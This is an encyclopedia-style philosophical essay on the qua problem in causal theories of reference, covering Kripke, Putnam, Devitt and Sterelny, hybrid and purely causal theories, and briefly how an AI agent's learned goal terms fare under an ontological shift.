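# The Qua Problem: What Fixes the Kind a Learned Concept Refers To

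## Causal reference and what it leaves undecided

The qua problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of language about how a word comes to name one kind of thing and not another. ("Qua" is Latin for "as" or "in the capacity of".) Many philosophers hold that a word such as "elephant" refers to elephants because early speakers were in causal contact with some elephants, not because anyone had a correct definition in mind. But an elephant is also a mammal, an animal and a large grey thing, so causal contact alone doesn't determine which of these kinds the word names. Something else must, and philosophers still disagree about what it is. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny made the problem prominent in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987, second edition 1999). The same problem arises for any concept learned from examples, including those that machine-learning systems form from their training data.

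### Why causal links replaced descriptions

For much of the twentieth century, the standard account of reference was based on descriptions. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a name refers to whatever fits a description the speaker associates with it, so "Aristotle" might refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great. Later versions replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions, some counting for more than others, and held that a name refers to whatever fits most of the cluster. In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of his 1970 lectures, Kripke (1980) argued that both versions are wrong about how a name gets its referent.

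Kripke's case rests on people who can refer to a thing even though they know too little to describe it, or describe it wrongly. All that many people "know" about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote which readers then ignored. If the description determined the reference, these people would be referring to Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", and their sentence "Peano discovered the axioms" would be true. It is much more natural to say that they are talking about Peano and are mistaken about him. They are also ignorant, because without the false description they have nothing that would single Peano out from other dead mathematicians.

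Kripke raises two objections to repairing the description so that "Peano" means the man to whom most people attribute the axioms. First, most people might by now correctly credit Dedekind, but a speaker who still held the outdated belief would nonetheless refer to Peano by "Peano". Second, and more fundamentally, people who attribute the axioms to Peano must already be referring to him, so the repaired description assumes what it was supposed to explain.

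Kripke replaced descriptions with a chain of speakers. Someone gives a thing its name, typically in its presence (Kripke calls this a baptism, others a dubbing), and other people pick the name up in conversation and pass it on. A later speaker refers to whatever was originally given the name, even if she has forgotten who she heard it from, as long as she intends to use it for the same thing her source did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new chain. Kripke insisted that this was a better picture and not yet a theory, and he said little about how the baptism works.

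Hilary Putnam independently reached much the same view about words for kinds. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. When he says "elm", he still refers to elms, because other members of his community can tell the trees apart and his use of the word depends on theirs. His better-known example involves no experts. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a long chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could distinguish this liquid from water. In 1750 neither planet had the chemistry to tell the two apart, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have shared every belief about the stuff each called "water". Yet Putnam argues that the first man's word referred to H₂O and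 the second man's to XYZ, because of the liquids around them rather than anything in their heads.

### Grounding, borrowing and the same kind

Devitt and Sterelny divide the causal theory of reference into grounding and reference borrowing. In a grounding, someone ties a term to something through causal contact, usually perceptual, with a sample of it. Everyone else borrows the reference by acquiring the term from other users, and need never meet the referent. As Jutronić (2019) presents the theory in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, every chain of borrowers goes back to a grounder.

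Devitt has written that the central novelty in the work of Kripke and Putnam was how little reference borrowing demands of the borrower, rather than the idea of dubbing. A borrower can be very ignorant or mistaken about the referent and still refer to it. But somebody must first fix the reference that is borrowed. If a grounding leaves open whether a word refers to elephants or to mammals, passing the word on to more people will not settle the question.

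A term can have more than one grounding. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) takes from Devitt and Sterelny a causal-historical view on which an initial dubbing fixes reference and later groundings probably do so too. Each time people apply "gold" to a fresh nugget, they tie the word to the metal again. Kripke had similarly remarked that various people may have discovered gold independently, so that it is hard to say which items made up the original sample, and that the sample grows as people find more gold.

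Multiple grounding also helps explain how a word's reference can change. Soames, in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, retells the standard case, which he credits to Gareth Evans among others. Disputed historical details aside, newcomers picked up the name "Madagascar" from local people who used it for part of the African mainland. The newcomers meant to follow local usage but mistakenly thought the name referred to the great island off the coast, and it now does. If the first grounding settled everything, "Madagascar" would still refer to the mainland. Soames attributes the change to what the newcomers wanted to communicate about. A defender of multiple grounding can add that contacts with the island gradually outweighed the earlier ones.

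A name like "Peano" refers to the thing at the start of the chain. "Gold" cannot work that way, because it has to cover all the gold there is, not only the first samples. The theory therefore relies on natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone has identified them. The usual examples are chemical elements and biological species. Kripke imagines a baptism, which he admits is artificial, in which someone declares gold to be the substance of which these items, or almost all of them, are instances. "Almost all" allows for a little fool's gold among the items, which people will later throw out as never having been gold. If the items turn out to be more seriously mixed, Kripke thinks that reactions will vary, and people might conclude that there are two kinds of gold or drop the word.

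Putnam uses a relation for the same purpose. He points at a glass and gives the liquid in it as an example of water. Anything else is then water if it is the *same liquid* as the stuff in the glass. This definition assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what his community has been calling "water", so it fails if the glass holds gin. Speakers need not know what makes two samples the same liquid. Putnam calls this a theoretical relation, meaning that it may take any amount of scientific work to find out whether two samples stand in it. The word "water" could therefore refer to all the H₂O on Earth in 1750, before anyone had heard of hydrogen.

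Kripke's formula contains the word "substance" and Putnam's contains "liquid", and swapping one for the other can change the term's extension. An ice cube is the same substance as the water in the glass but, strictly speaking, not the same liquid. If the word were "drink", the term would cover the gin as well. Kripke concedes that "gold" is as vague as the notion "same kind", and adds that this ordinarily makes no practical difference. But "same kind" has a more serious problem than vagueness. Two things can be of the same kind in one respect and of different kinds in another, so the phrase has no definite meaning, even a vague one, until someone specifies the respect.

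Requiring the kind to be natural does not help much either. *Two approaches to natural kinds* (Crane, 2021) distinguishes two projects. Philosophers of science look for categories that support induction and explanation, while philosophers of language look for what natural kind terms refer to. Even if philosophers of science produced a complete list of such categories, a single animal would belong to many of them, and philosophers of language would still have to explain which one the word for that animal refers to.

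### The forms of the problem

Sterelny named the problem in *Natural Kind Terms* (1983). Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, notes that Sterelny raised it at three points. Nothing seems to determine whether a dubber is naming an individual or a property. If it is an individual, nothing seems to determine which one, and the same problem arises if it is a property.

The standard example comes from *Language and Reality* and concerns an echidna, a spiny, ant-eating animal of Australia and New Guinea. Devitt and Sterelny point out that a person who grounds a word in an echidna also has in front of her a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal, of which only echidnas and the platypus survive), a mammal and a vertebrate. Her word is supposed to refer to everything that shares the sample's underlying nature, but the echidna has more than one, each shared with a different set of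 animals. This leaves open which kind she named.

The problem takes different forms, and an answer to one may be useless for another. Suppose a woman points at an orange kitten and utters a new word. She might have named the kitten, its species, or its colour. Her grammar helps to show which, since "I dub you Felix" introduces a name and "I dub this a felix" introduces a word for a kind. But she chooses her grammar to fit an intention she already has, and that intention is something more than her contact with the kitten.

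Even when the namer is clearly naming an individual, the name has more than one candidate referent. In Devitt's example, which Jutronić repeats, a cat called Nana peers around a corner, and the person naming her sees her head for a few seconds. Why does "Nana" refer to the whole cat, and not to her head or to a time-slice of her (the cat during those few seconds only)? Papic adds another candidate, the cat minus its hair.

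Peter Geach, whose view Kripke reports in a footnote, thought that pointing is always ambiguous in this way and that the speaker has to apply a sortal to remove the ambiguity. She must name Nixon as *that man*, or her hearers could take her to be pointing at his nose. A sortal is a concept of a sort of thing, and it brings two criteria with it. Its criterion of application settles what falls under it: Nana is a cat and the cushion is not. Its criterion of identity settles when one of these things is the same one again, which makes it possible to count them and to follow them through time. The cat who went out this morning and the cat now on the sofa are one cat, and her head is not a second one. "Orange thing" has a criterion of application only. There is no answer to the question how many orange things are on the sofa, because the cat, her tail and every hair on it all qualify. (Philosophers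 dispute whether anyone really needs a sortal in order to pick something out.)

The two criteria bear on different parts of the qua problem. A coarse sortal is enough to make "Nana" name a whole cat that lasts for years, since "mammal" and "animal" rule out heads and time-slices just as "cat" does. But it does not help someone who is trying to introduce the word "cat", because she needs to distinguish cats from other mammals.

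That difference belongs to the third form, the choice among kinds. Jutronić uses the example of horses, which are also mammals and vertebrates, and also asks why the candidates should include only natural kinds, when people also sort the world into kinds such as pets. Every horse is a mammal, so those two kinds are nested. Horses and pets only overlap, since many horses are not pets and most pets are not horses. Either way, a grounder has several candidates, but a wider range of samples can separate overlapping kinds much more easily than nested ones.

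A fourth form concerns the causal chain between the sample and the speaker. Papic discusses a man who meets an elephant in a forest and names it, and she points out that every link between the encounter and his utterance is causally relevant to what he says. Light bounces off the animal's skin, a pattern forms on his retina, and his visual system responds. He would not have spoken if any of these steps had been missing. If a word refers to what caused its grounding, why does this one refer to elephants and not to the retinal patterns they produce? The candidates here are different things at different distances from the speaker, rather than different ways of classifying one thing. Grounding the word through several senses would help somewhat, because a man who only hears or touches an elephant has no such pattern on his retina. But the word could still refer to all the effects that elephants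 have on people's sense organs, taken together.

All this worried Devitt and Sterelny partly because they wanted causal contact to explain how words and thoughts come to be about things in the first place. If the grounder succeeds because she is thinking of the animal as an echidna, her thought is already about echidnas, and, as Jutronić complains, the theory now relies on aboutness that it has not explained. Devitt had worked on the problem since 1981, but in 2015 he wondered in print whether the struggle had been a mistake and whether the question was more for psychology than for philosophy.

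### What more samples can and cannot do

Multiple grounding, which uses several samples instead of one, solves only half of the problem, for a simple logical reason.

Let the samples be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and call a kind a candidate if it contains all of them. A further sample can't add candidates, and it rules out exactly those that don't contain it. Suppose a kind K lies wholly inside another kind L (K ⊂ L), as the echidnas lie inside the monotremes. Every member of K is also a member of L, so L remains a candidate as long as K does. In particular, if the word really refers to K and all the samples are Ks, no number of samples will rule out L.

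There are short-beaked and long-beaked echidnas. Echidnas also belong to the spiny animals, a kind that cuts across the zoological ones and includes hedgehogs and porcupines.

| Examples so far | Candidate kinds that remain |
|---|---|
| A short-beaked echidna | short-beaked echidna, echidna, spiny animal, monotreme, mammal, vertebrate |
| The same, and a long-beaked echidna | echidna, spiny animal, monotreme, mammal, vertebrate |
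| The same, and a thousand more echidnas of both sorts | echidna, spiny animal, monotreme, mammal, vertebrate |
| The same, and a platypus as a negative example | echidna, spiny animal |
| The same, and a hedgehog as a second negative example | echidna |

The second sample helps because it rules out a kind that was too narrow. The next thousand rule out nothing more. Adding a platypus to the positive samples would change the list of candidate kinds, but it would remove "echidna", the kind the word was meant for, and keep "monotreme", "mammal" and "vertebrate".

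Kripke's allowance for impostors makes the problem slightly worse. If a kind need contain only *almost* all of the samples, then one long-beaked echidna among a hundred short-beaked ones might be an impostor, like the fool's gold in the pile, and the narrower kind, short-beaked echidna, remains a candidate. The wider kinds that include both also remain candidates.

A negative example, something that someone presents as *not* of the kind, rules out every kind that contains it. If it belongs to K, it also belongs to every kind wider than K, so the platypus rules out monotremes, mammals and vertebrates together. A frog would have ruled out only vertebrates, which is why the useful negatives are near misses. The hedgehog is necessary because the platypus has no spines and so doesn't rule out spiny animals, the kind that cuts across the others.

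The table ends with a single kind partly because it began with only six. Suppose instead that any set of animals could be a candidate. If m animals have no label yet, 2ᵐ sets agree with all the labels so far, one for each way of sorting the remaining animals into members and non-members. Ten unlabelled animals leave 1,024 candidates. Negative examples can single out one kind only after something else, such as a restriction to natural kinds, has reduced the candidates to a short list.

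A causal theory also has to explain what makes something a negative example. A learner can have causal contact with a platypus just as with an echidna. The platypus becomes a negative example only when somebody refuses to apply the word to it, and that person must already be treating the difference between the two animals as one that counts. The absence of platypuses from the samples is not a refusal, but it can still be evidence for a learner who assumes that the samples were drawn at random from the whole kind, since a thousand echidnas in a row would be a very unlikely draw from the vertebrates. In that case, the sampling assumption rules out candidates, so it is a selecting factor (the general name here for whatever reduces the candidates to one) in addition to the causal contact.

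A speaker may never have to decide whether "echidna" refers to a species or to all monotremes. The question is harder to avoid for an agent that has to act on the term after its picture of the world has changed. Suppose an agent learned "echidna" from animals that people showed it, and its goal is to keep the echidnas on some island alive. Later it replaces its model of the world with one that has different basic categories, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper on artificial agents. The new model might contain genomes and breeding lineages but have no entry for "echidna". One proposal is that the term should keep referring to whatever it referred to before, regardless of what the agent believed about it. This is in the spirit of Kripke and Putnam, for whom "water" kept its referent when chemistry arrived. But the proposal works only if the term had one old referent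 and something still available to the agent determines which. The animals it saw belonged to a species, an order and a class. They were also members of one island population and of a group of small spiny things that dug for ants, and the new model adds candidates that the old one could not have expressed. It remains open whether the agent can carry the term across with only a record of its samples, or whether it also needs to have kept some information about the sort of thing the term was for.

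## Hybrid theories, which add a description of the sort of thing named

On a hybrid theory, causal contact and a description in the namer's mind together fix a word's reference. The best argument for this view is that a person's contact with an echidna can be exactly the same whether she is introducing a word for echidnas or one for monotremes. The contact ties the word to a particular sample, and the description determines which of the sample's kinds she is naming. Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, opposes hybrid theories but accepts that what she names needs explaining. He notes that Devitt and Sterelny did not seriously doubt that people name roughly what one would expect, but people could have named something else, so something should explain why they did not.

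The argument shows only that someone who names echidnas must differ in some way from someone who names monotremes. The difference might lie in what their brains respond to, or in how they go on to use the word, rather than in a description. But people do have thoughts about what they are naming, and can often report them. Someone who says "I name that animal species 'tiger'" has made it fairly clear that she isn't naming the stripes.

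### How little the namer has to know

Devitt and Sterelny proposed that the person who grounds a word must think, consciously or not, of the cause of her experience under a general category such as "animal" or "material object". If she sees Nana's head come round the corner and thinks of what she sees as an animal, "Nana" names the whole cat, because heads and time-slices of cats are not animals.

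This concedes much less to the description theory than it seems to. A description theorist needs a description that only Nana satisfies. Here "animal" is enough, though it is true of billions of creatures, because the namer's contact with Nana already excludes the others. The namer may also wrongly believe that Nana is male, a kitten and from next door. Kripke's cases of ignorance and error therefore pose little problem for the proposal. Most of them concern borrowers, and Jutronić explains that Devitt and Sterelny did not change their account of borrowing. People who thought whales were fish still referred to whales. Devitt and Sterelny thought that even a borrower needs a partly correct description only for words like "pencil", which do not name natural kinds.

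But the description must be informative. Reinikainen counts a description as trivial if it rules out no other description. By this measure "thing" is trivial, since a tiger and its stripes are both things. He considers "material or physical thing" borderline. This is awkward for Devitt and Sterelny, because "material object" is one of their two examples, and a cat and its head are both material objects. "Animal" narrows down what "Nana" names far more.

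But a sortal as coarse as "animal" is not enough to name a kind. The namer also needs some idea of how wide the group is. "That animal species" works for tigers but not for echidnas, which are a family of several species. Someone who said it in front of a short-beaked echidna would have named only the short-beaked ones. The first people to name animals also probably did not think in terms of species, families and orders. Devitt and Sterelny admitted that they found it very hard to say what determines which of a sample's natures is relevant.

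Amie Thomasson, who works on the metaphysics of ordinary objects, bases her answer on theirs. On her view, a name has application conditions, which determine what sort of thing it could apply to. In an example that Jutronić reports, "Hokusai" refers to the Japanese artist because the people who named him implicitly intended the name for a human being. Jutronić objects that nobody has specified exactly what they implicitly intended, and that this is the same qua problem again.

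Thomasson can partly answer this, because people's behaviour can reveal an implicit condition. If the namers would withdraw "Hokusai" on discovering that they had baptised a bundle of cloth, they were already treating something like "human being" as a condition. But "person" and "animal" would explain their reaction equally well. Such reactions can show that there is some condition, and roughly how wide it is, but they are unlikely to show which of several similar conditions the namers had in mind.

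### Described properties and a conjectured cause

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher (2000) developed a more exact version for natural kinds. Their definition, quoted in Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, starts from a range of samples, a range of foils (things that are not of the kind), and a list of properties φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ. Every sample has all of the properties, and every foil lacks at least one. The term refers to everything with the inner constitution that helps to cause each of the properties in each of the samples and is absent from all the foils.

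The definition works like a procedure of elimination. For a sample s and a property φ, let C(s, φ) be the set of all the factors that together cause s to have φ. Now keep only the factors that belong to every one of these sets:

⋂ C(s, φ), taken over all samples s and all listed properties φ

We then remove anything left that isn't part of the samples' inner constitution or that a foil also has. If exactly one inner constitution remains, the term refers to the things that have it.

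The namers of gold might describe their samples as yellow, malleable and ductile (easy to draw into wire). The warmth of the room may help make a nugget malleable, but it isn't part of the nugget. Metallic bonding also helps and is inside the nugget, but copper has it too, and copper is a foil because it is the wrong colour. The atomic number 79 helps cause all three properties, and none of the foils has it. The namers need not have heard of atomic numbers, because they conjecture only that *something* inside the samples is responsible for the properties on their list. If that conjecture is false, the term does not refer.

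Foils are negative examples, as the platypus and the hedgehog were for "echidna". Almost all of the 2ᵐ sets of animals that fit a given list of labels are arbitrary collections, and membership in an arbitrary collection does not make anything spiny. The causal requirement therefore excludes these sets, which negative examples cannot do by themselves. It doesn't exclude wider natural kinds so easily. Whatever vertebrates have in common presumably plays some part in causing an echidna's spines, as it does in causing most features of its body, so it takes a foil to exclude vertebrates. Stanford and Kitcher's definition takes the foils as given, so it doesn't explain why the community counts the platypus as a foil, and that choice determines whether "echidna" refers to echidnas or to monotremes.

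Acids, which Stanford and Kitcher also discuss, are a harder case than gold. For centuries people recognised acids by their typical effects, such as tasting sour, corroding things and turning blue litmus paper red. Thyssen (2023), in *Are Acids Natural Kinds?*, describes how chemists began to suspect a common ingredient. Antoine Lavoisier thought it was oxygen, whose name means "acid generator". He was wrong, since hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. On Stanford and Kitcher's definition, Lavoisier could still have been referring to acids, because the definition requires only that the samples' effects have some common inner cause, and he was mistaken about what that cause is.

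It is less clear which kind he would have been referring to. In the 1920s Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry defined acids as substances that donate protons, and Gilbert Lewis defined them as substances that accept a pair of electrons. Thyssen argues that all Brønsted acids are also Lewis acids, while some Lewis acids, such as boron trifluoride, have no proton to give. The two kinds are nested, like echidnas and monotremes, so a shelf of vinegar and sulphuric acid contains samples of both. Some philosophers of chemistry doubt that acids have a common inner constitution. Thyssen reports that Alexandru Manafu thinks acids share a function that different microstructures can perform, much as clockwork and a digital circuit can both keep time. If Manafu is right, the definition implies that "acid" never referred to anything, which is hard to believe because people applied the word so successfully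 to vinegar. Thyssen himself thinks that acids do share a microstructural property, an empty low-energy orbital (a place that an incoming pair of electrons can occupy). The definition would then have something to select, but whether it selected the wider kind would depend on what the community had been using as foils, and there may be no good record of that.

### Words that refer to nothing

Hybrid theorists also want to explain how an attempt at naming can fail. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought burning things give off, and no such substance exists. But they introduced the word in the presence of real fires, so they were in causal contact with something. If contact were enough, the word should refer to whatever that was. People who spoke of "witches" were likewise in contact with the women they accused. On the hybrid view, a grounding fails when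 the associated description is false of the thing in question. Nothing in the fire fitted what chemists believed about phlogiston, and none of the accused had magical powers. An informative description would be enough to select among candidates, but hybrid theorists also require the description to be true so that naming can fail.

Few people oppose the explanation for "phlogiston". Reinikainen agrees with Max Deutsch, who also defends purely causal grounding, that the best a purely causal theorist can do with highly theoretical terms is to appeal to descriptions too. They disagree with hybrid theorists about kinds that people can see and touch.

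Thomasson imagines ornithologists who coin the term "Key sparrow" for what they take to be a new race of sparrows in the Florida Keys. They later find that everything they had taken for one was a machine planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson thinks they should then say that there are no Key sparrows, not that Key sparrows are robots. If so, the term refers only if the things it was coined for fit the description "bird", or something close to it.

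Not everyone shares her reaction. Reinikainen thinks that the ornithologists failed to name a race of sparrows and accidentally succeeded in naming a kind of machine. People often fail at what they intended and in doing so manage something else, and he asks hybrid theorists to explain why naming should be different. Deutsch's position is in between. He allows that a description may have fixed the reference of "Key sparrow", and that the naming then failed. But in a similar story by Ron Mallon, in which Adam means to name an animal species and the "elephant" before him is a robot, Deutsch thinks that the naming succeeds. Reinikainen complains that the two stories are too alike for this, and that philosophers need some criterion, other than what sounds right, for when a description is a condition on reference. (His own criterion for observable kinds is whether the samples share a property that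 explains their similarities, as the machines do and the supposed witches did not.)

Stanford and Kitcher's definition supports Thomasson only if "bird" is on the list of properties. Otherwise the term refers to the machines, because they all have the same internal mechanism, which causes them to look and sound like sparrows. Hybrid theorists can therefore disagree about the case that was supposed to favour them, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on it without experiments on how speakers use such words.

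### When the namer has the wrong category

Kripke considered the possibility that cats are really demons planted among us by a magician. He was inclined to say that cats would then have turned out not to be animals. But if the people who introduced "cat" had to think of what they were naming as an animal species, and that description had to be true, it would follow that there are no cats and never were. Richard Miller, who defends a purely causal theory, makes a similar objection with a real case. Medieval European scholars were badly wrong about the underlying nature of magnets, and Miller asks how they could have been mistaken about magnets unless they were referring to them.

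Miller's magnet case is not much of a problem for a hybrid theorist. The scholars were wrong about *why* a lodestone attracts iron, but they were right that it is a stone and that it attracts iron. A description made up of such facts is both true and informative. The case shows that a namer doesn't need a correct theory of the kind's inner nature, and neither version of the hybrid theory requires one.

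The demon cats cause more difficulty, since "animal" is the category Devitt and Sterelny suggested. They could substitute a vaguer one, such as "creature", which might also apply to demons, but a vaguer category rules out fewer candidates.

| What the namer has in mind | Candidates it rules out | If the "cats" prove to be demons |
|---|---|---|
| that thing | none | "cat" never had a definite referent |
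| that creature | parts, time-slices, colours | cats are demons, but "cat" might mean any kind that includes them |
| that animal species | parts, time-slices, colours, and groups wider or narrower than a species | there are no cats |
| whatever inside these things makes them furry, whiskered and good at catching mice | anything that does not help to cause all these features, or that a foil has too | cats are demons, provided that the demons share an inner constitution |

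The last row, which follows Stanford and Kitcher, handles this case best. Surprises in science are mostly about what things are like inside, and a description of fur and whiskers stays true through those. It would fail only if people had been wrong about how cats look and behave, which is much rarer.

A hybrid theorist could also defend "animal" and reject Kripke's verdict. Anyone who says there are no Key sparrows has some reason to say there would be no cats in his case. If the two cases still seem different, multiple grounding might explain why. The ornithologists grounded their term a few times, always as a term for a bird. People have grounded "cat" millions of times while thinking of cats as pets, mousers, nuisances and gods, so an error in one category matters less. This explanation would preserve both verdicts, but the theorist would have to give up the idea that a single category,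 present at every grounding, selects the referent.

### Where the first category came from

Suppose the first users of "cat" had to think of cats as an animal species. Then "animal species" must already have referred to something. On a hybrid theory, this required a further true and informative description, perhaps "kind of living thing", which raises the same question. The series can't end in a trivial description, because that would rule nothing out. Reinikainen presents this regress as one of the main reasons to reconsider purely causal theories.

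Reinikainen supports it with a finding he takes from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Children learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle", apparently not simply because they hear the more specific words more often. They also find it more natural to classify an unfamiliar object under a basic-level kind (one at the level of "dog") than under a wider one. If the first speakers of human language resembled children in this respect, they could refer to dogs before they could describe them as animals. Reinikainen acknowledges that this is a conjecture, since nobody knows how language began.

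The finding about children is weaker evidence than it looks. A child who learns "dog" from her parents can borrow its reference, and Devitt and Sterelny never required borrowers to have the right category. Children also may not acquire concepts in the order they learn words. The hybrid theory requires a namer to think of something as an animal, which she might do for years before she learns the word "animal". The evidence would count against the theory only if it showed that children can introduce a new word for a kind without having any wider concept that covers its members.

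Moving from words to concepts does not end the regress, because the concept *animal* also has to get its reference from somewhere. Stanford and Kitcher face the same question about the properties on their list. They specify that the community already uses terms for those properties, so their definition explains how people add a word to a language but not how they could acquire their first ones. Devitt and Sterelny accepted this consequence and wrote that the qua problem gave them ample motivation to look elsewhere for an explanation of how reference is ultimately fixed. The hybrid theory could therefore still account for most words, but the regress shows that at least some concepts must have their reference fixed in another way. A critic can then ask why the reference of "cat" could not be fixed that way too.

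### Kripke's sceptic and the added thought

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presented an argument that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5

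Every sum she has done fits both functions. If she recalls an instruction she once gave herself, the sceptic reinterprets its words. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, points out that Kripke considered many replies but not a causal theory of reference, which might seem to supply the sort of fact the sceptic says is missing. Colin McGinn had remarked, for example, that there are no aardvarks in the causal chain behind his use of "tiger".

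Martin Kusch (2006) argued that Kripke was right to leave the causal theory out, because of the qua problem. Kusch's sceptic claims that "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke until 2006 and Putnam afterwards. A causal theorist will answer that Putnam had nothing to do with the baptism. But on a hybrid theory the baptiser also had a thought about what she was naming, for instance that it was an individual. The sceptic then asks why her thought was about individuals rather than *quindividuals*, which are made up of time-slices of two different people. Removing the thought would bring back the qua problem, so the theorist is left with a thought that the sceptic can reinterpret.

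Douglas replies by appealing to assertability conditions, the conditions under which other speakers will accept what someone says. He thinks these conditions constrain how people use words, whatever one makes of Kripke's argument, and depend entirely on the causal chain that links a word to its referent. If people had baptised Sam as "Bob", they would now accept "Bob" and reject "Sam". The same holds for the words in which a baptiser thinks. Nobody would accept "individual" for something that is half Kripke and half Putnam, which rules out the sceptic's interpretation and keeps the added description safe.

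Jutronić answers that Douglas has explained how a community keeps its speakers' usage consistent once a word is in use. That bears on borrowing, whereas the qua problem is about how the first use acquired its reference. The causal chain also doesn't necessarily select one interpretation just because assertability conditions depend on it. Until 2006, everything that people accepted about individuals was equally true of quindividuals, so the sceptic can reinterpret the record of what speakers accept just as he reinterpreted the record of sums. Douglas says that even if there were no fact about what "individual" means, there would still be clear conditions under which people accept the word. That is close to Kripke's "sceptical solution", which Douglas says he is not defending.

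Kusch's charge may still prove less than he wants. If the sceptic is right, nobody means anything by "plus" either, so the hybrid theory is no worse off than any other theory of meaning. The qua problem would remain even if someone refuted the sceptic, because echidnas and monotremes are both legitimate kinds, and we can wonder which of them a word names without interpreting anyone's thoughts in a strange way.

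### Devitt's later view

Devitt's 2015 suggestion that the problem may belong to psychology appears in a footnote. (Jutronić dates it to 2002, probably by mistake, since she gives the page number of the 2015 paper.) In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025), Devitt sets out a theory that fits the suggestion. On this theory, a name acquires its referent when that object is the focus of a speaker's perception, and for ordinary names this causal link fixes the reference "fully". He keeps a hybrid account for phrases that contain a descriptive word, such as "that cat". Perception largely determines the referent of such a phrase, but he favours the view that "cat" also contributes. He also thinks that a theory of language should do without intentions to refer, so he can't explain the naming of Nana by saying that the namer intended the whole cat.

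On this theory, "Nana" names the cat and not her head if the cat was the focus of the namer's perception. Psychologists can investigate what makes someone perceive the whole cat when only the head is in view, and they might find that perception itself relies on a category such as "animal". In that case, the description would be in the namer's visual system rather than in her thoughts.

Devitt's paper is about terms for single objects, and it is hard to see how its answer could work for kinds. A cat and her head are different objects, and a speaker can attend to one or the other. But someone naming echidnas and someone naming monotremes can both be attending to the same whole animal.

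## Purely causal theories

Defenders of a purely causal theory have to find something other than a true description in the speaker's mind that distinguishes someone who names echidnas from someone who names monotremes. They need not do this for every word, because the regress of descriptions could end at even a few words whose reference is fixed causally. Reinikainen attempts it only for words for observable kinds.

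### An ability to recognise the kind

When Sterelny named the problem in 1983, he also proposed a solution, which Jutronić sets out. The namer must have in mind some causal powers of the sample, such as catching mice or eating cockroaches, that come from a structure common to the kind. She must also have, or acquire, a reasonably reliable ability to tell members of the kind from other things. Sterelny thought of this ability as a skill, like recognising a shape, rather than a set of beliefs. He also thought it depends partly on the namer's surroundings. That would explain how someone in 1750 could reliably recognise water, since there was no XYZ on Earth to fool her.

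Miller objected in 1992 that the second requirement rules out too little. Someone who can recognise kangaroos can also recognise speedy herbivores, hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food. She has the required ability for each of these kinds, so the requirement doesn't show which one she named. Miller did not discuss the requirement about causal powers, but Jutronić thinks it has the same weakness. A cat has some of its powers because it is a cat and others because it is an animal, and the namer would already need to have the right ones in mind.

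Sterelny could reply that only one of these abilities guides the use of the new word. The namer applies "kangaroo" to kangaroos but not to other tourist attractions, such as the Sydney Opera House. But something must explain why meeting the animal tied her word to that ability, and Miller's own theory is meant to explain this. On Miller's account, a speaker who perceives a thing *x* can ground a term on the kind Q if *x*'s being a Q gives her a reliable ability to discriminate Qs. The kangaroo in front of her is also a tourist attraction, but its being one did not give her the ability to recognise kangaroos. Miller says that no description needs to be added, because "the qua is built into the causal power".

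Miller tests rival claims about the referent with counterfactuals:

- If the word refers to marsupials, then had the animal been a marsupial but not a kangaroo, the speaker would have learned to recognise marsupials.
- If the word refers to kangaroos, then had the animal been a kangaroo but not a marsupial, she would have learned to recognise kangaroos.

The first test gives the result Miller wants. If the animal had been a koala, the speaker would have learned to recognise koalas, and she would not have applied her word to wombats. So the word doesn't refer to marsupials. The second test is harder to interpret. If kangaroos are necessarily marsupials, a kangaroo that isn't one is impossible, and on the standard account a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is true whatever its "then" clause. Miller would do better to ask what would follow if zoologists *found out* that kangaroos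 had never been marsupials. The speaker would still have learned to recognise kangaroos, just as people can recognise cats even if cats turn out to be demons.

Wallabies are a more serious problem than koalas. They look like small kangaroos, and someone who has met one kangaroo may well use her new word for both. If so, her ability covers a wider kind than kangaroos. Miller's theory therefore makes the reference depend on how finely the namer sorts animals afterwards. Jutronić objects that people can name a kind without being able to discriminate its members. Reinikainen agrees, giving the example of someone who has seen only very hairy cats and won't call a hairless one a cat. He thinks it is still a cat, because animals can share a structure whether or not anyone can recognise it. Miller could answer that a reliable ability need not be perfect and that hairless cats are rare, but this answer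 doesn't work for wallabies, which are not rare in Australia.

Jutronić also objects that the animal in front of the namer is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, so she must *think* of one or the other. This assumes what Miller denies. He holds that people are often unaware of the properties that gave them an ability, and that children with fewer than a hundred words learn to react differently to dogs and to cats. For him this is a brute fact, and any descriptions people come up with play no part in it. Jutronić is more convincing when she replies that an ability to react to dogs doesn't explain why the reaction is to dogs rather than to some wider kind. A child and a differently built creature could meet the same dog, and the creature might go on to treat all mammals alike. Since the dog was the same, at least part of the explanation would have to lie in how each of them learns.

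### The beaker and the elephant

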